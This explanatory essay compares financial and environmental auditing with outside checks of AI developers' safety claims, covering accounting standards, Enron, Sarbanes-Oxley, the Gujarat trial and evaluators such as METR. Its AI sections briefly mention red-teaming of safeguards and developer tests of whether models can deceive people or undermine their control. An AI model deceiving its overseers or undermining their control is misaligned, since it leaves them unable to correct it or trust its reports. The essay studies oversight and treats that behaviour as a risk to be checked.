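# Three requirements for an independent audit, and whether AI safety claims meet them

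## What an audit is and what AI developers claim about safety

An audit is an independent examination of the evidence for a claim. The auditor judges the claim against a stated standard and reports to people who rely on the claim but cannot check it themselves. For example, shareholders and lenders don't see a company's ledgers, so an outside accountant examines them and publishes an opinion on the company's accounts.

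Developers, meaning the companies that train and release advanced AI models, also make claims that outsiders struggle to check. A developer may state that a model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, that a filter stops dangerous requests, or that its staff finished certain tests before release. These are safety claims, and customers, insurers and governments act on them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders lack reliable ways to tell whether such claims are accurate. They think publishing more information would be only a partial solution, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Other industries deal with this by having auditors read the confidential material and publish a conclusion. Six companies agreed under a White House accord to hire outside auditors by the end of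 2026, so what such an auditor would have to do is now a practical question.

Outsiders have good reason to rely on an audit only if it meets three requirements. The first is independence, which means the auditor has no ties of money, employment or loyalty to the party making the claim and is free to report what it finds. The second is record access, which means the auditor can examine original evidence it chooses, not only summaries the audited party prepared. The third is an external standard, which someone other than the audited party writes and amends. The accounting profession's own texts support the first two requirements almost directly, but the third only in part.

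### How the accounting profession defines an audit

Textbooks still use a definition of auditing from the American Accounting Association's *A statement of basic auditing concepts* (1973). MyEducator's *Audit Defined* reproduces the definition, which describes auditing as "a systematic process of objectively obtaining and evaluating evidence" about assertions concerning economic actions and events. The auditor establishes how closely those assertions correspond to "established criteria" and communicates the result to "interested users". Because the auditor measures the fit between assertions and criteria, an audit that uses poor criteria can produce a clean result even when the underlying state of affairs is bad.

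ISAE 3000 is a closer model for auditing safety claims than financial audit standards are. It is the international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial information, such as a sustainability report or compliance with a law. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) is a national edition of it. Every engagement under the standard has at least three parties. The responsible party is responsible for what is being examined. The practitioner, the standard's word for the auditor, gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion. The intended users use that conclusion to make decisions. For a safety claim, the responsible party is the developer, and the users might be customers, regulators or investors.

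The practitioner cannot be the responsible party or an intended user. The responsible party may use the report too, but at least one other intended user must exist. A tester who reports only to the developer has therefore not given assurance in the ordinary sense, however good the tests are. The tester and developer may still agree to follow the standard's principles, but the report must then state that its use is restricted to the developer. Either the responsible party or the users may hire the practitioner, who must demonstrate independence in every case, according to the guide to the three-party relationship from ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales.

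Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner may accept an engagement only if they have no reason to believe the independence rules will not be met. The ethics code behind the standard covers both independence of mind and independence in appearance, which is the part users can see.

Access to records is also a precondition. The practitioner must expect to be able to obtain the evidence needed to support the conclusion, and the practitioner decides the nature, timing and extent of the procedures. Guidance in the standard suggests having the client acknowledge that it must provide all the relevant information it knows of, anything else the practitioner requests, and unrestricted access to staff. A restriction that keeps the practitioner from getting needed evidence is called a scope limitation. If the client proposes terms with a limitation so severe that the practitioner expects to be unable to reach a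 conclusion, the practitioner must decline the engagement unless the law requires accepting it.

ISAE 3000 only partly supports the requirement for an external standard. Its criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and vague expectations do not qualify. Criteria from law, or from recognised expert bodies with a transparent process, are normally presumed suitable. But ISAE 3000 also permits criteria designed for a single engagement, as long as the result does not mislead the users. Having the intended users help select the criteria counts in the engagement's favour but is not compulsory. An accountant could therefore follow the rules and still judge a developer against criteria the developer wrote. The reason for a stricter requirement is that users who cannot follow the technical content of a criterion also cannot tell whether it is complete or neutral. They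 need some other reason to trust it, and the most obvious one is that the party being judged did not write it.

### Discovering a problem, reporting it, and having a rule against it

The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo gave the best-known formula for audit quality in 1981. In the passage that Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, quote, quality is the "market assessed joint probability" that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. "Market assessed" means that this is a probability as buyers and investors judge it. A joint probability is a product:

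audit quality = P(discovers the breach) × P(reports it, given discovery)

Access to records mainly affects whether an auditor discovers a breach, and independence mainly affects whether the auditor reports it, though an auditor who fears losing a client may also search less thoroughly. DeAngelo also argued that large audit firms deliver higher-quality audits because a firm with many clients has more to lose if one cover-up is exposed. Simunic and Stein found parts of this argument very vague, particularly the link between what a firm stands to lose and its chance of discovering a breach. Their criticism is fair, because the risk to its reputation gives a firm a motive to report a breach but doesn't give it access to records.

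Both kinds of failure turn up in practice. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021) collects the allegations against auditors in 141 enforcement releases from the US securities regulator and 153 shareholder lawsuits. The most common allegation, in 200 cases, was a failure to gather sufficient competent evidence. Failure to express an appropriate opinion came up in 156 cases and lack of independence from the client in 122. Most of the cases ended in settlements, so the counts show what regulators and lawyers thought had gone wrong but don't prove it. The counts also leave out audits in which the auditor did everything right but the accounting rules allowed the problem, because both groups frame their complaints as violations of auditing standards.

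DeAngelo's formula has the same gap, because it starts from something that is already a breach. DeFond and Zhang (2014), in *A review of archival auditing research*, widened the definition of audit quality to "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality", which depends partly on the company's own reporting system as well as on the auditor. For AI safety claims it helps to add a separate factor for the standard. This factor is an extension made here and is not DeAngelo's:

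P(a problem reaches the users) = P(the standard counts it as a breach) × P(the auditor discovers it, given that it counts) × P(the auditor reports it, given discovery)

Suppose a developer has 100 serious safety problems (all numbers here are invented). The developer wrote the audit standard, and its wording counts only 5% of the problems as breaches. The auditor has excellent access and would discover 90% of the breaches, and it is independent enough to report 90% of what it discovers. Users would then hear of about four of the 100 problems (0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0405). Perfect discovery would raise that only to 4.5, while a new standard that covered half the problems would raise it to about 40. Even a mediocre audit, at 50% on every factor, would reveal more problems than the original one, at 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

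The result is the same whether the 5% applies to discovery or to reporting, and users who receive a clean report cannot tell which factor was low. In practice the factors will be less separate, because a developer that drafts the standard may well also choose the auditor and control access. Auditors have some defence against a bad standard. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who finds partway through the engagement that the criteria are unsuitable must consider withdrawing. An auditor who stays must give a qualified or adverse conclusion, or decline to give one.

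### Evaluations, red-teaming, reviews and certificates

Much of the outside scrutiny of AI models is not called auditing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorted this scrutiny by function in its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which does not cover broader AI auditing.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. Outside assessors may re-run its tests to see whether the results hold. They may review the method, for instance to check whether a test of knowledge about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only general microbiology. Or they may review the whole argument from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe. Confirmation is the closest of the three functions to an audit, but in the Forum's account it lacks an external standard, because assessors work within the developer's existing framework and check whether the tests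 match "internal requirements".

Robustness means testing the same safety claim by a different method, which the assessor selects. It includes adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which testers try to bypass a model's safeguards as a malicious user would. These assessors can find problems the developer never thought to look for. A successful attack proves a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less because, as the Forum acknowledges, outcomes depend heavily on the testers' skill and even expert teams may miss new methods.

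Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff, such as biosecurity specialists who design a test for internal use. The Forum describes this work as less about evaluating safety claims than about extending the developer's capacity. A specialist who designed a test would also make a poor auditor of it later. ICAEW warns that in ordinary assurance, too, practitioners who help design a client's controls threaten their independence when they later judge those controls.

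Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" as the umbrella term for all such work, and they treat an audit as one particular kind. The differences look like this:

| Activity | What the outsider does | Basis for judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Tests what a model can do or tends to do | A score or threshold, often the developer's | A measurement |
| Red-teaming | Attacks a model or its safeguards | Whether the attack works | Known weaknesses |
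| Review | Reads the developer's methods and reasoning | Expert judgement, or the developer's framework | Comments or a conclusion |
| Certification | Checks conformity with a named standard | That standard | A formal statement of conformity |
| Audit | Examines evidence of its own choosing for a claim | An external standard | An opinion for those who rely on the claim |

An evaluation or a red-team exercise can supply evidence to an audit. A certificate can be based on an audit, depending on what the certifier examined. "Review" causes the most confusion, because accountants use the word for a lighter check than an audit. ISAE 3000 makes a corresponding distinction between reasonable and limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states an opinion. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less, perhaps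 relying more on questions to staff, and states only whether they found anything that suggests a material misstatement. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels for the same purpose.

### From a safety framework to a release decision

A developer usually makes a safety claim after a series of internal steps. The first step is a safety framework, a document in which the developer states which risks it tracks, at what thresholds, and what it will do when a model reaches one. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has been at version 3.4 since July 2026. It includes sections on the contents of the company's risk reports, redactions and external review.

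Staff then test the model, typically in two stages. The first is a capability assessment, which checks whether the model has crossed a threshold. According to a companion report from the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically test whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, automate cyberattacks or do AI research autonomously. Some also test whether it can deceive people and undermine their control. If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer adds safeguards and does a mitigation assessment to check whether they work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer uses that judgement to help decide whether to release the model, hold it back or train it further.

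The developer publishes its account of the tests in a system card, or model report, which usually appears with the model, so outsiders tend to read the reasoning after the developer has decided to release it. Developers differ in how much of their method they disclose. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines what three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025 included and omitted: those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It compares them against STREAM, a standard for reporting on chemical and biological benchmark tests. A reporting standard helps readers see how a developer tested a model, but it does not settle how safe the model has to be.

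A risk report covers a company's models together. Anthropic's first report aimed to evaluate the catastrophic risks its systems pose, given their capabilities and the measures against those risks. The published version has a redacted appendix. The second report covers February to July 2026 and is 186 pages long. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions (misalignment) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

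The developer writes the thresholds, picks the tests, words the results and decides on release, while also competing on capability and speed. Outsiders can be involved, and since April 2026 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, has had the power to request external review of risk reports. Self-reporting can still be candid. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), praised the company for voluntarily disclosing alarming things and was moderately reassured, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". An audit would give readers some evidence for that presumption, because ISAE 3000 counts omissions as misstatements and requires the auditor to look for them.

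### Four kinds of safety claim

An auditor would need to examine different things depending on what the developer has claimed, and a single system card may contain several kinds of claim.

A capability claim states what a model can or cannot do, such as that it cannot meaningfully assist with developing biological weapons. The evidence consists of test results, the test questions, the scoring rules, the exact model version and a record of how hard the testers tried to elicit the ability. Negative claims are hard to support because a low score may reflect a weak model or a weak test. High scores are also hard to interpret when a test saturates, meaning that models score so near the top that it no longer separates one level of ability from another. Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" in August 2026, but with less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated,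 according to rud.is.

A safeguard claim is about a protective measure, such as a classifier that automatically screens for dangerous content. Red-teaming shows how a classifier performs under attack on a given day, but an auditor would also need configuration records and operating logs for the whole period of the claim. For example, according to rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in the same risk report an eleven-month classifier gap that it had not noticed earlier, and retroactively revised its assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. Design documents alone would be poor evidence that no such gap had occurred, because they describe how a safeguard should run. For reasonable assurance, ISAE 3000 requires practitioners to do more than ask the responsible staff when they evaluate the design of the relevant controls and determine whether the client has put them in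 place.

Process claims are about the developer's conduct, for example that it ran the tests before release or that a safety team could object and be heard. Testing the model provides no evidence about these claims, so the auditor needs dated records, minutes, drafts and interviews. The auditor also has to choose the sample, because a developer that picks its own examples can pick the releases that went smoothly.

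In a compliance claim, the developer states that it has met a law, a voluntary commitment or its own safety framework. The evidence is whatever the rule calls for, which may be any of the kinds above, and a reading of the rule itself. Who wrote the standard matters most here. An honest auditor with full access could correctly confirm that a company followed its own framework, even if the framework has no rule against the problem that users care about. If the company is also allowed to amend the framework, it can change the text so that what would have been a breach next year counts as compliance.

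## How auditors lose their independence

In DeAngelo's formula, an auditor must first discover a breach and then report it, and the second step depends mainly on independence. In most audit markets, the audited company chooses the auditor, pays the fee, can replace the auditor, and may buy other services from the same firm or later hire its staff. These ties can change a report even if nobody offers a bribe.

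### From the first fee to the final report

Auditors come under pressure before the audit begins. A company has reason to choose an auditor that will probably approve its accounts, which gives audit firms a reason to look accommodating. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, point to "low-balling", in which a firm sells the audit at a discount and hopes to earn the money back through higher fees or other work. A firm that has done this can't afford to lose the client early.

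Suppose the client wants to count a large sale in this year's revenue, but the auditor thinks it belongs in next year's. If the auditor insists, it may lose the account, since clients are more likely to switch auditors after a critical report. A large firm can absorb the loss of one client, but the partner in charge may have built a career on that account. The partner can most easily avoid the conflict by deciding that the rules allow the client's treatment, and accounting rules are often vague enough to make that plausible.

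An accounting firm that also sells consulting to a client has more to lose in a dispute, because an angry client can take away the consulting work as well as the audit. By 1999, services other than auditing brought in 66% of revenue and 70% of profits at the major accounting firms. A firm that consults may also have to audit transactions it helped to design. Independence also suffers, less obviously, when auditors take jobs with clients. An auditor who hopes to work for a client wants to make a good impression there, and once a former colleague runs the client's finance department, the auditors are checking a friend's work.

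The argument that these ties lower audit quality is stronger than the evidence for it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues concede that only indirect evidence links the hiring and firing of auditors to worse audits. On consulting fees, they cite three studies that found signs of bias and six that cast doubt on that finding. Defenders of consulting also argue that a firm with deep knowledge of a client's business can audit it better. These effects are hard to study because researchers usually see only the audited accounts, not the true ones.

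### Collusion and unconscious bias

An auditor can approve bad accounts deliberately or after sincerely coming to believe they are acceptable. Economists have mostly modelled the deliberate version, in which the auditor chooses between auditing honestly and colluding with the client's managers. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) argue that the real problem is unconscious bias, which can lead even honest and meticulous auditors to distort the numbers. Bazerman and Loewenstein made a similar case with Kimberly Morgan in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997), without accusing auditors of corruption.

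The two problems need different remedies. Heavier penalties may deter an auditor who colludes, because that auditor weighs the gain against the chance of punishment. They have much less effect on an auditor who believes the report is right and so doesn't expect to be punished.

Moore and colleagues (2006) use psychological research to explain how the bias works. People who want a particular conclusion notice the evidence for it and judge contrary evidence more harshly. They are also more willing to approve someone else's self-serving proposal than to make one themselves. Auditors are usually in the position of approving a proposal, because the client drafts the accounts.

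One hypothesis is that small concessions can then grow, so that an honest misjudgement ends in deliberate collusion. In the article's example, an auditor accepts a borderline practice in the first year. In the second year, the client goes slightly too far, and objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third, the accounts clearly break the rules, but the auditor signs in the hope that the client will fix them, and by the fourth both are covering up the violations.

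*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether auditors favor the party that hires them. The study gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that they had been hired by an investor considering the company. Those hired by the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those hired by the investor, a statistically significant difference. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not significantly.

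The eight-point gap is modest, but the experiment involved no real client, fee or career. The auditors had just come from Arthur Andersen after its collapse and had signed a consent form with "Auditor independence and bias" in the title, so they had reason to be careful. But the experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth, because the cases had no clear answer, and the auditors working for the investor may have been too strict.

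The second experiment did have a benchmark, an expert panel's $14 million valuation of a fictional company. The 112 participants, recruited through newspapers and campus flyers, worked in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. After advising their side, the agents gave the experimenters a private valuation and earned extra money if it came close to the experts' figure. The sellers' agents averaged $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' valuation.

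Some agents had received a flat fee, some a share of their side's result, and some the prospect of future business, but the pay scheme did not significantly affect the private valuations. With only 56 agents in six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. Every agent in a third experiment received a flat fee, and the gap between the two sides appeared again. In that experiment, 57% of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts', and 25% were right.

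So taking a side seems to be enough to bias a person's judgement, even when they then try to be neutral and have a financial incentive to do so. But the agents began as open advocates, which auditors are not supposed to be, so the result applies most directly to a firm that advises a client and then audits it.

If much of the bias is unconscious, investigators will rarely find an email that proves it. The US securities regulator, the SEC, looked for such evidence in its 2000 hearings on auditor independence, and industry lobbyists replied that nobody had shown that consulting had tainted a single audit. That reply proves little, but a theory that predicts no written evidence is also hard to test on any one audit, so it has to be tested by comparing many.

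### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy company that had moved into trading, was the seventh largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, including about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

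Andersen also did some of Enron's internal auditing. Enron called the combination "an integrated audit", and its directors regarded it as an advantage. Andersen helped to design some of Enron's most complex deals, then audited the accounts in which they appeared. These included deals with LJM, a group of private funds that Enron's own finance chief ran. Andersen billed $5.7 million for advice on LJM and one other partnership alone, on top of its regular audit fees.

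At a meeting in February 2001, people at Andersen discussed the conflict of interest of Enron's finance chief, estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and decided that they could manage the risks, according to documents obtained by congressional investigators (Fox News, 2015). The next month, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from his role overseeing the Enron audit at Enron's request. Andersen also had an internal group to hold its auditors to professional standards. Moore and Loewenstein (2004) describe how this group lost influence as the firm's salesmen gained it, and how Andersen's leaders overruled its recommendations on the Enron account.

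Enron's board said it knew nothing of these concerns. Its audit committee asked Andersen every year whether it was independent, and accepted the answer. When a senator asked the committee's chairman, a former accounting professor, whether an auditor had ever admitted to being too close to management, he said no: "They would not last very long if they did that." In late 2001 Andersen concluded that the accounting it had recommended for a group of off-the-books deals broke the rules. The correction cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion.

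Unconscious bias can't be the whole explanation here, since Andersen's staff expressed misgivings among themselves while the firm went along with the accounts. The case also doesn't prove that consulting was to blame, although people often tell it that way. Without any consulting, Enron would still have paid Andersen $25 million a year and could still have switched to another auditor.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

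After Enron and a still larger accounting scandal at the telecoms company WorldCom, the U.S. Congress passed *Public Law 107–204* (2002), better known as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Two years earlier the SEC had proposed banning auditors from selling several kinds of consulting, but after heavy lobbying it settled for making companies disclose the fees. The act went further. These are its main rules on independence as Congress enacted them:

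| Tie to the client | What the act requires | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and payment | A committee of independent directors appoints, pays and oversees the auditor | The company still provides the money and can still change auditors |
| Other services | An auditor may not sell the company eight listed kinds of service, including bookkeeping, systems design and internal auditing | Tax work and other unlisted services, if the committee approves them in advance |
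| Long relationships | The lead partner and the reviewing partner must step aside after five years in a row | The audit firm itself can stay indefinitely |
| Jobs with the client | A firm may not audit a company if its chief executive or a top finance officer worked on that audit for the firm in the year before | More junior jobs, and senior ones after the year has passed |

Several of these rules address what went wrong at Enron. Under the act, Andersen could not have sold Enron internal auditing, and a committee, rather than management, would have settled disagreements about the accounts involving a partner like Bass. But Enron already had an audit committee, and none of the members interviewed by Senate staff had ever telephoned Andersen while serving on it, so barring directors from taking consulting fees may not be enough to make them question the auditor.

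Moore, Tetlock and colleagues think that the act improved the appearance of independence more than actual independence. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore had proposed much stronger reforms in 2002. In his summary of their article, Martin lists fixed-term contracts during which a client can't dismiss its auditor, fees set at the start, a ban on rehiring the same firm when the contract ends, and a complete separation of auditing from consulting and tax work. An auditor on such a contract would have nothing to gain financially from pleasing the client. Three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of compulsory firm rotation, but Congress only ordered a study of it.

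The act thus moved power over the auditor from the client's managers to its directors, but the client still held that power. A field experiment in India later tested what happens when the client loses it.

### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, industrial plants with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. The plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year to measure pollution in its water and air. On paper, the regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could disqualify a firm for false reports. The rules also barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, which is the kind of firm rotation that Congress had declined to impose.

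The system didn't work well. Plants in the ordinary system paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, well below the estimated cost of doing one properly, which suggests that some auditors never took all the readings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative in 2009 and 2010 (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Their sample was all 473 plants they judged subject to the audit rule in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left 240 in the ordinary one.

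The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how close an auditor's readings came to the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

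To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the back-checks, a measure of their spread. They then averaged the results separately for water and air, and averaged those two figures. A score of zero meant perfect agreement.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at plants in the old system. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors there had reported 73% of readings as just under the legal limit (75% to 100% of it). Only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range. The auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the colleges found 59%. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

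The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the result. But some false reporting remained. Auditors under the new system put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. This result is less certain than the one on reporting because part of it comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose because the reductions came from the worst polluters. These plants had the most to fear from honest reports,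 since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for the largest violations.

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the comparison with the old system measures only their combined effect. Isolating the effect of random assignment, for example, would have required another group of plants with randomly assigned auditors and no other changes. The researchers had too few plants for that, and they doubted that some of the changes would work alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep auditing as before. Auditors known for leniency would also still win business if they weren't randomly assigned, even with back-checks in place.

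The trial provides some evidence about the separate parts of the package. Reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old one, when the accuracy bonus began. That suggests the bonus mattered, but something else may have changed at the same time. Audit firms that had recently had a back-check also reported more accurately at plants in the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check there too. There is no similar evidence for random assignment or central payment, the two reforms that remove the client's power over its auditor. The trial is good evidence for the whole package, but it doesn't show whether those two reforms would work without the others.

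Paying auditors for accuracy seems to have worked in Gujarat, although paying for accuracy did not remove the bias in the valuation experiments. One likely reason is that much of the false reporting in Gujarat was deliberate. An auditor who invents readings can stop, whereas the agents in the laboratory did not realise how far off they were. A pollution reading also has a fairly clear right answer that someone else can measure. Many accounting judgements don't, so it is harder to design rewards for accuracy.

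### Credit ratings

The credit rating market has the same basic structure. A company or bank that issues a bond usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay, and investors rely on the rating. The issuer can switch to another agency if it expects a better rating there.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest business interests affect credit ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside a single agency that assessed complex debt securities. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued ratings, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

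Neither study is an experiment, and two agencies might disagree simply because they use different methods. But a disagreement caused by method would not obviously grow with the amount of business at stake. The first study is also evidence against honest ignorance as the explanation, since people inside the agency had better judgements than the ones it sold.

### Reputation and liability

The main counterargument is that auditors have a lot to lose. An audit is only worth buying if outsiders trust it, so a firm that approves false accounts risks its whole business for one client. Shareholders can also sue it. DeAngelo uses this reasoning to argue that larger audit firms are more independent, but research on whether they are has been inconclusive.

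Andersen's collapse shows that the threat is real. The firm surrendered its US licences in 2002 after a court convicted it on criminal charges over its handling of the Enron audit. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but the firm's reputation was too damaged for it to recover, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*. Yet the threat did not make Andersen act on its own concerns in February 2001, even though regulators had already found that it conspired to hide accurate accounting data at Waste Management, which overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion. Andersen was certain to earn its fees right away, while a scandal was only a possibility. The partners who gained from the account would also share any losses with others. Congress had also reduced accounting firms' liability for securities fraud in 1995.

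Famous failures like Enron may be a biased sample, because audits in which a firm protected its reputation by standing up to a client don't become scandals or the subject of Senate reports. In Gujarat, however, researchers measured ordinary audits and found that false reporting was routine. Auditors there also faced disqualification if the regulator caught them, but the plants hired them, so a reputation for leniency was worth money.

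Gujarat's audit firms were small and little known, and reputation may well give a few famous firms a stronger incentive to be accurate. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives in concentrated markets, but they think recent US history shows that concentration isn't enough without regulatory oversight. They also found some evidence that accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat, which suggests reputation had some value there.

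Reputation can reward accuracy, though, only if someone finds out which auditors are accurate. In Gujarat, checking an auditor's reading took a second reading from the same chimney a week or two later. Investors learned that Andersen's audits of Enron were inaccurate only when Enron was already failing. A false assurance about a rare danger from an AI model could go unnoticed for much longer, because the danger might not occur for years.

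## How independent the assessors of AI developers are

The people who check AI developers' safety claims range from the developers' own employees to civil servants. Some take the developer's money and others refuse it, but nearly all depend on the developer for access to its models and records. The table lists them in order, starting with those closest to the developer.

| Assessor | Who pays | Who can end the relationship | Who controls publication |
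|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's safety team | The developer | The developer's managers | The developer |
| Internal audit reporting to the board | The developer | The board | The developer |
| Paid contractor, such as Accenture | The developer | The developer, within the contract | Depends on the contract |
| Nonprofit that takes no fee, such as METR | Donors | The developer, by withdrawing access | The nonprofit, apart from redactions |
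| Government institute, such as UK AISI | Taxpayers | The developer, where testing is voluntary | The institute, within terms agreed with the developer |

The order is rough, because a contractor with a guaranteed five-year contract might find it easier to report unfavorable findings than an unpaid nonprofit that the developer can dismiss at any time.

### Employees and internal auditors

According to the Frontier Model Forum, AI developers' internal teams typically carry out both the capability and mitigation assessments, and developers bring in third parties "where appropriate". Internal safety staff know the model best and can catch a problem while it is still easy to fix. But they work for the people who want to release the model, and often own shares in the company.

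An internal audit department is more independent. It checks other departments' work and reports to the board of directors, so an executive who skipped a test can't edit the finding. Internal auditors would be most useful for checking process claims, such as whether required tests took place before release, because they can read the minutes and emails. Little is public about whether AI developers' internal auditors examine safety claims. Even if they do, their reports go to directors rather than outsiders, and any response depends on the directors. Enron's board also had internal auditing, some of it done by Andersen, but learned little from it.

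### Accenture, METR and the UK's institute

In September 2026, Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" and no standard for how embedded evaluators should report what they find. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture even though it says pooled or government funding would be better.

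This is also the normal arrangement in accounting, except that a listed company has to replace an auditor it dismisses. An AI developer that drops a voluntary evaluator may only have to explain why it broke a promise.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, runs on donations and has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies, though it has used free model access and computing credits from them. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. METR therefore has no fee to lose, but AI companies could still withdraw its access.

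Some nonprofit assessors do take money from companies. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, asks for-profit firms to cover its costs for some assessments and accepts no payment for others. It discloses in its public reports which arrangement applied, and it never accepts funding that depends on the results.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the most financially independent of the developers, but it is much less independent in its access to models, which it has to negotiate with them. In *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first evaluations, the institute says it wants enough time with a model to report back to the developer before release, and wants guarantees that the developer won't log its tests. It also says it needs to work with companies on how much information to share.

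### Anthropic's criterion

Under Anthropic's own test for independence, published in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they are evaluating or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators in the same announcement.

The ban on equity is clear and easy to check, but dependence on a client's fees is harder to judge. Accenture has tens of billions of dollars in yearly revenue, so it can survive without Anthropic's fees. However, a test applied to the whole firm would miss any pressure on the people at Faculty who run the Anthropic work, just as it would have missed the pressure on the Andersen partners who audited Enron.

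METR and SecureBio don't seem to depend on Anthropic for their income, but no outside evaluator can examine an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. Read strictly, a ban on operational dependence would rule out every embedded evaluator. Anthropic presumably means something narrower, such as that evaluators shouldn't rely on it for staff or management, and it would help if Anthropic said so.

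### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

The evaluators have also written rules for themselves. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist of minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. The Forum is a group of about a dozen organisations that test AI systems or work on how others should test them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, founded the Forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

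An evaluation does not meet AEF-1 if the developer, which the standard calls the "system provider", had organisational or financial control over the evaluator. For other potential conflicts of interest, the main requirement is that the evaluator disclose them. The checklist includes specific questions about these conflicts, such as whether a competitor holds equity in the evaluator, or whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer.

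The other conditions concern how evaluators do the work. SecureBio helped to write AEF-1 and has described how it follows each part:

- On access, it asks for versions of the model without safety filters or safety training, since an attacker might get around both. If its access was too limited for a sound judgement, the public report says so.
- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the wording of its reports.
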